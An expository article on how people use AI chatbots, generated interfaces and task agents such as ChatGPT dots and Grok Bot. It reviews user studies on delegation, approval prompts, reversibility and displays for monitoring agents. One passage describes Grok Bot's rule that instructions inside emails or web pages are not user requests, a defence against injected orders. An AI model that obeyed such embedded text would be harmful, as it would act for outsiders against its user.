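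None of these figures measures whether people understood more or made better decisions, and some of the raters' comments give reason not to assume that they did. On a question about market research, many raters thought both answers were reasonable but still described the generated one as more professional and its advice as sounder. Chen and colleagues warn that a polished, tool-like presentation could make people overconfident in answers that contain mistakes.

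Two studies of factory data did measure performance, though they compared a chatbot with a conventional dashboard, a fixed screen of charts and tables. In the smaller study, *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), 20 people, mostly with a background in computer science, did two tasks with each interface. Twelve rated the chatbot more useful and two the dashboard. If speed mattered, 15 said they would choose the chatbot and three the dashboard. If they needed to be confident, 18 would choose the dashboard and nobody the chatbot alone. Participants explained that they could see the underlying figures on the dashboard, while some had repeated a question to the chatbot to check whether its answer changed.

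The performance results were less clear than the participants' opinions. The chatbot was significantly faster on two of the four tasks and more accurate on one, but with so few participants, the other differences could easily be due to chance.

The same group then recruited 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries for *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026). Each manager used either a GPT-4o chatbot or a dashboard for three tasks of increasing difficulty. The easiest task was to find the day with the lowest consumption, which took the chatbot group an estimated 81 seconds and the dashboard group 118. The chatbot group was also more accurate, at 93 per cent against 86, although the paper is inconsistent about whether that difference is statistically significant.

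The chatbot lost its advantage on the hardest task. Its users took 380 seconds and scored 47 per cent, compared with 339 seconds and 50 per cent for the dashboard, but these differences were too small to favour either tool. Overall accuracy was about the same. The managers found the chatbot less mentally demanding, though by a smaller margin on the harder tasks, and were no more willing to base a decision on its answers alone.

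Figliè and colleagues suggest that a dashboard keeps many figures in view at once, whereas a chatbot user has to remember earlier answers or scroll back to them. That explanation is plausible, but the tasks always came in the same order, so by the third task the dashboard users had also had time to learn an unfamiliar screen. Newer models than GPT-4o would probably answer more of the hard questions correctly, but a manager would still need a way to check the answers.

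Neither study let people point at a chart and ask about it, but some participants in the smaller one suggested something similar. One wanted both interfaces at the same time, and another thought a dashboard was better for people who don't yet know what to ask and a chatbot was better for people who do.

### Learning a layout that changes

The dashboard users needed practice, which points to an objection to generated interfaces. People become fast with software because the buttons stay where they are. If a model designs a new layout for every request, users have to learn the interface again each time. Chen and colleagues note that earlier software that adapted itself to its users sometimes became less predictable and harder to control. One of their raters preferred the chatbot because most people already know how to use one, and called the generated version "a somewhat complex and unfamiliar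 app".

Raters in their study also judged the generated interfaces easier to learn, by 84 per cent to 10 against Claude's text and 55 to 35 against GPT-4o's. But "learnability" here meant how easily a newcomer could get started, and the raters judged each interface only once. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Leviathan and colleagues tested whether someone who opens a generated budget planner every week can still use the habits they learned the week before.

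A changing layout hardly matters for a bill splitter that four friends use once. For repeated work, developers can keep the controls constant and let the model change the content. ChatGPT's flashcards work this way, since the user taps a card to turn it over and marks whether the answer was right, whatever the subject. Leviathan and colleagues could also make their pages look alike by specifying colours and fonts in the instructions, but a consistent style doesn't help much if the buttons move.

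Another solution is to generate the interface once and save it. GitHub stores a canvas as files, either on one developer's computer or with the team's shared code, so people can return to the same canvas and learn where everything is. They can also ask the agent to redesign it at any time, so one person's improvement to a shared canvas may move a button that everyone else has learned to find.

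## Handing whole tasks to agents

People who favour agents want users to delegate whole tasks instead of carrying out the steps themselves. They think that even a better conversation or a better control panel leaves the user doing too much of the work. If a model keeps the budget, for example, nobody has to learn where the buttons are in a budget planner. When a model can finish a task, the user mainly needs a way to set the goal, check progress and judge the result.

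In *Intent by Discovery*, the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen argues that the change from operating software to supervising it matters more than the use of natural language. People using ordinary software choose each command and look at its effect before choosing the next, whereas people using an agent say what they want and leave the procedure to the system. Nielsen thinks a usable request has three parts: the outcome, the constraints, and a "delegation boundary" that sets what the agent may do. "Plan my Chicago trip" gives only the outcome. The agent also needs to know the budget, which meetings can't move, and whether it may buy tickets or only prepare options.

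The user still has to put all this into words, which Nielsen considers a serious barrier for the many people who find writing hard. He expects graphical interfaces, such as a canvas, to remain, but mostly for inspecting and correcting work an agent has already done.

In June 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI would turn ChatGPT into a "superapp" built around coding tools and agents. "Chat is dead," a senior employee told the newspaper. Entrepreneur's *‘Chat Is Dead’*, which summarizes the report, gives a commercial reason. Businesses supplied 40 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, and the company wanted that share to reach 50 per cent by the end of the year.

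The product that followed, ChatGPT Work, was less drastic. It is an agent for longer jobs that uses technology from the coding app Codex. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*, more than five million people were using Codex every week, over a million of them for tasks outside software development. But OpenAI kept the chat, and its *Getting started with ChatGPT* (2026) advises beginners to use Chat for a quick answer or a short draft, and Work for a larger task with a "clear, reviewable output".

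### One task from goal to result

On 29 September OpenAI introduced dots, agents that keep working between conversations. Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. The user gives it a goal, connects the apps it needs and separately decides what it can do on its own. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes different settings for when ChatGPT may read a connected account and when it may take actions there.

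Voorhees (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s Dots* that his dot started with access only to its own computer and asked for more as his tasks required. He found the requests well paced, and they made him comfortable letting it do more.

Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, describes a demonstration in which a dot, an OpenAI agent, orders dinner. The dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two deliveries with prices. The user picks one, and the dot shows the order details and waits for approval before placing the order. Dots can also look through connected apps while the user is busy, but OpenAI says they use read-only tools for this background research.

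The user makes two decisions and never has to ask for dinner. This is close to Julian Lehr's ideal of the grandfather who passes the butter unasked, except that the dot needs access to the user's calendar. Users who want more control can write rules that block certain actions or require approval for them, and can watch the dot's activity and redirect it. Users always have to do some jobs themselves, such as changing a password.

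In *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, Reynar (2026) quotes a launch example from OpenAI's early testing. A dot, one of these agents, found that its user had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved. Reynar, whose company sells workplace software, is more concerned about the user's colleagues. A person's first dot works for that person, but if a supplier emails a new renewal date, the colleagues who have to act on it also need to know.

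The same day, OpenAI added automations that start when something changes in a connected app. A user might ask ChatGPT to follow a channel in a messaging service and summarize new information whenever it arrives. The user writes the instruction once and doesn't have to prompt ChatGPT again for each update.

Grok Bot, a similar agent from Elon Musk's company xAI, puts its requests for approval in the chat. xAI's *Use Grok Bot* explains that a system called Auto Review checks each action first and lets most of them run. When an action needs approval, a card shows the action and its details, sometimes with a warning that it can't be undone. The user can allow the action once, always allow it or deny it. Auto Review takes account of what the user has asked for, but text from an email or web page doesn't count as a request, because otherwise anyone who could email the user could try to give the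 bot orders. If the bot started the work without the user, the request for approval expires after about ten minutes.

### Texting an agent

Hoeijmakers (2026) writes in *ChatGPT Dots* that he read OpenAI's announcement several times and struggled to see what was new, because he could already automate recurring tasks and delegate complex work. After a few days with a dot, he began to see that it was different because it could also start a conversation.

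On 28 October, four months after "Chat is dead", OpenAI added another place to chat by letting Pro subscribers in the United States text their dots through iMessage or RCS, the successor to SMS. The dots can text them with updates. Users can also send photos and voice messages, as Priyadarshini (2026) reports in *OpenAI now lets you text your ChatGPT Dot agent*. The dot has the same memory and connected apps as in ChatGPT.

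A short instruction to an agent, a progress report or the approval of an invoice fits easily into a text message, and people already check their messages all day. Huyen's Kenyan acquaintances did their banking in much the same way.

A chat is worse at keeping several jobs apart. At launch each user could have only one dot, so everything Voorhees asked for went into a single long thread that he couldn't search. He moved larger projects into separate Codex threads and had the dot manage them. OpenAI told him it planned to allow several dots per user.

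### Fewer clicks, but not clearly less time

Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, measured what people do when they can either carry out a task themselves or delegate it. They built a website for managing posts and users, and connected an AI assistant to the same functions as the buttons and forms. Seventy-three undergraduates each did 16 small tasks in the same order, such as editing a post, deleting a user or creating a new role. Twenty-three had no assistant, 25 could use it as they liked, and the researchers told the other 25, the "AI-First" group, to rely on it as much as possible.

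| Average per task | AI-First | Free choice | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 5.71 | 8.05 | 9.99 |
| Pages opened | 1.56 | 1.91 | 2.14 |
| Scrolls | 8.44 | 7.87 | 10.50 |
| Seconds | 46.6 | 51.9 | 48.2 |

All three differences in clicks were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not (p = 0.77). Dizon and colleagues conclude that speed is no reason to avoid the assistant. But the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the speeds were equal. The group with a free choice took about five seconds longer per task than the AI-First group, and the study was too small to show whether that was more than chance.

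The AI-First group could still use the ordinary screens, and often did. For every type of task, people with access to the assistant sent it fewer than 0.4 messages on average. The experiment therefore compares people who used an assistant occasionally with people who had none, so it doesn't show how delegating a task compares with doing it by hand. The click counts also need some caution, because using an assistant replaces clicking with typing, and the researchers didn't count keystrokes.

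Still, the drop in clicks is striking given how few messages people sent. One sentence could replace the clicks needed to find, open and change a record. Dizon and colleagues recommend that designers make each task quick to state and easy to confirm, and worry less about sustaining a long dialogue.

Some participants used the assistant for many tasks and others for hardly any. Such differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in use, and the instruction to rely on the assistant raised average use only modestly. The researchers suspect that a general tendency to trust machines explains these differences, but they didn't measure trust. They advise against making delegation the default, which seems sensible if people differ this much.

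The experiment provides little evidence about the jobs that dots are for, because its tasks took less than a minute and participants had nothing else to do while the assistant worked. An agent that spends three hours on a report while its user is in meetings could save the user a lot of time even if it worked no faster than a person.

### Checking the work and undoing it

That saving shrinks if the user then has to spend two hours checking the report. Someone who receives a finished job has to work out what happened, including decisions they would mostly have seen if they had done it themselves, such as leaving out a doubtful figure. Nielsen expects checking to become the bottleneck as execution gets easier. Checking a dinner order is easy because the restaurant and price fit on one screen. Properly checking a rerun research analysis, another of OpenAI's examples for dots, could mean repeating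 much of the work.

Mistakes can also be harder to reverse. As with the hotel booking in Rome, editing the conversation won't recall an email that an agent has sent to a client. xAI warns users that approving an action "does not reverse work already completed". Even a user who approves every step may discover at step six that step two was wrong, and be left with work that is hard to undo.

The usual reply is to show people what the agent will do before it does it. The early tester's invoice was only a draft until he approved it, so a mistake would only have meant another draft. This works when the mistake is visible in the preview. He could see at once if the client was wrong, but he could catch a wrong fee only if he remembered what he had agreed.

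Confirmations also become less useful if people approve everything out of habit. Nielsen would let routine work proceed without interruption and slow people down when the stakes are high, for example by asking for separate approvals or adding a three-second countdown. The threshold should depend on who is using the agent, because a $500 transfer is large for a personal bank account but trivial for a corporate finance department. Dizon and colleagues found no sign that people would be this cautious on their own. Their participants used the assistant at least as often for deleting records as for updating them, although the differences between types of task weren't significant. The researchers want previews, confirmations and reversible operations to be at least as strong when an agent acts as when a person clicks.

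Nielsen also recommends that an agent begin by drafting, then carry out low-risk actions, and touch important systems only after it has built up a record of reliable work. Voorhees also expanded permissions gradually, but he did so within days, as tasks came up and he grew comfortable, which is a much weaker test than the one Nielsen recommends.

Nielsen wants agents to provide a receipt after a task, listing what the agent changed, what it assumed and what the user can still undo. The website in Dizon's experiment did part of this by taking people straight to the page the assistant had changed. For jobs that last hours, Nielsen suggests agreeing at the start on a time limit, a maximum cost and a definition of "done". These are sensible proposals from an experienced designer, but he offers no tests of them.

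Better models reduce the need for all this but don't eliminate it. In an evaluation by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots, produced unintended outcomes 89 per cent less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Extra confirmations and automated review improved Astra's results further. The percentage reduction doesn't show how often the remaining failures occur, which users would also want to know when deciding how closely to check.

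### Keeping an eye on an agent

Progress displays are the only reply that has been tested directly in an experiment. In August, Nielsen (2026) reported in *UX Roundup* that a better display had cut the errors left in an agent's work by 48 per cent without requiring more attention. The figures come from *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which 30 people did arithmetic while an agent copied marks into a spreadsheet. The researchers had told the agent to put two random errors in each column of 16. Participants lost 12 points for every wrong mark that remained, which gave them a reason to check.

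Participants worked with three interfaces in turn. The first was an ordinary chat log, and another added a small window with a written summary of what the agent was doing. The third, Sidekick, added a screenshot to the window and a background colour that changed from green through yellow and orange to red as failed actions accumulated. At red, the agent stopped and waited for help. When participants returned to the spreadsheet, Sidekick also replayed the agent's actions with spoken commentary.

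An average of 2.51 errors per session remained with the chat log, 2.32 with the written summaries and 1.31 with Sidekick. Sidekick's improvement over chat was statistically significant. Its higher overall score, 162.6 against 148.3 for chat, narrowly missed significance (p = 0.079), which Nielsen doesn't mention. Participants scored higher with either one than when working alone (about 115). The written summaries didn't reliably improve on working alone, and one participant complained that the window's unchanging colour "made it seem everything was fine".

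Sidekick's colours have a similar weakness. The window turned yellow only after more than three failed actions in a row, so the colour was better at showing that an agent was stuck than that it had typed one wrong mark. Participants liked the colours, but the replay and screenshots may have done more to expose the planted errors.

The study doesn't establish Nielsen's conclusion that displays like this let one person supervise more agents with less attention. Each participant watched a single agent for eight minutes at a time, and the time they spent on each check didn't differ significantly between the interfaces. Participants found the work less demanding with an agent than without one, but no less demanding with Sidekick than with the chat log. One said that "you still have to check the agent" and that "monitoring becomes an extra task".
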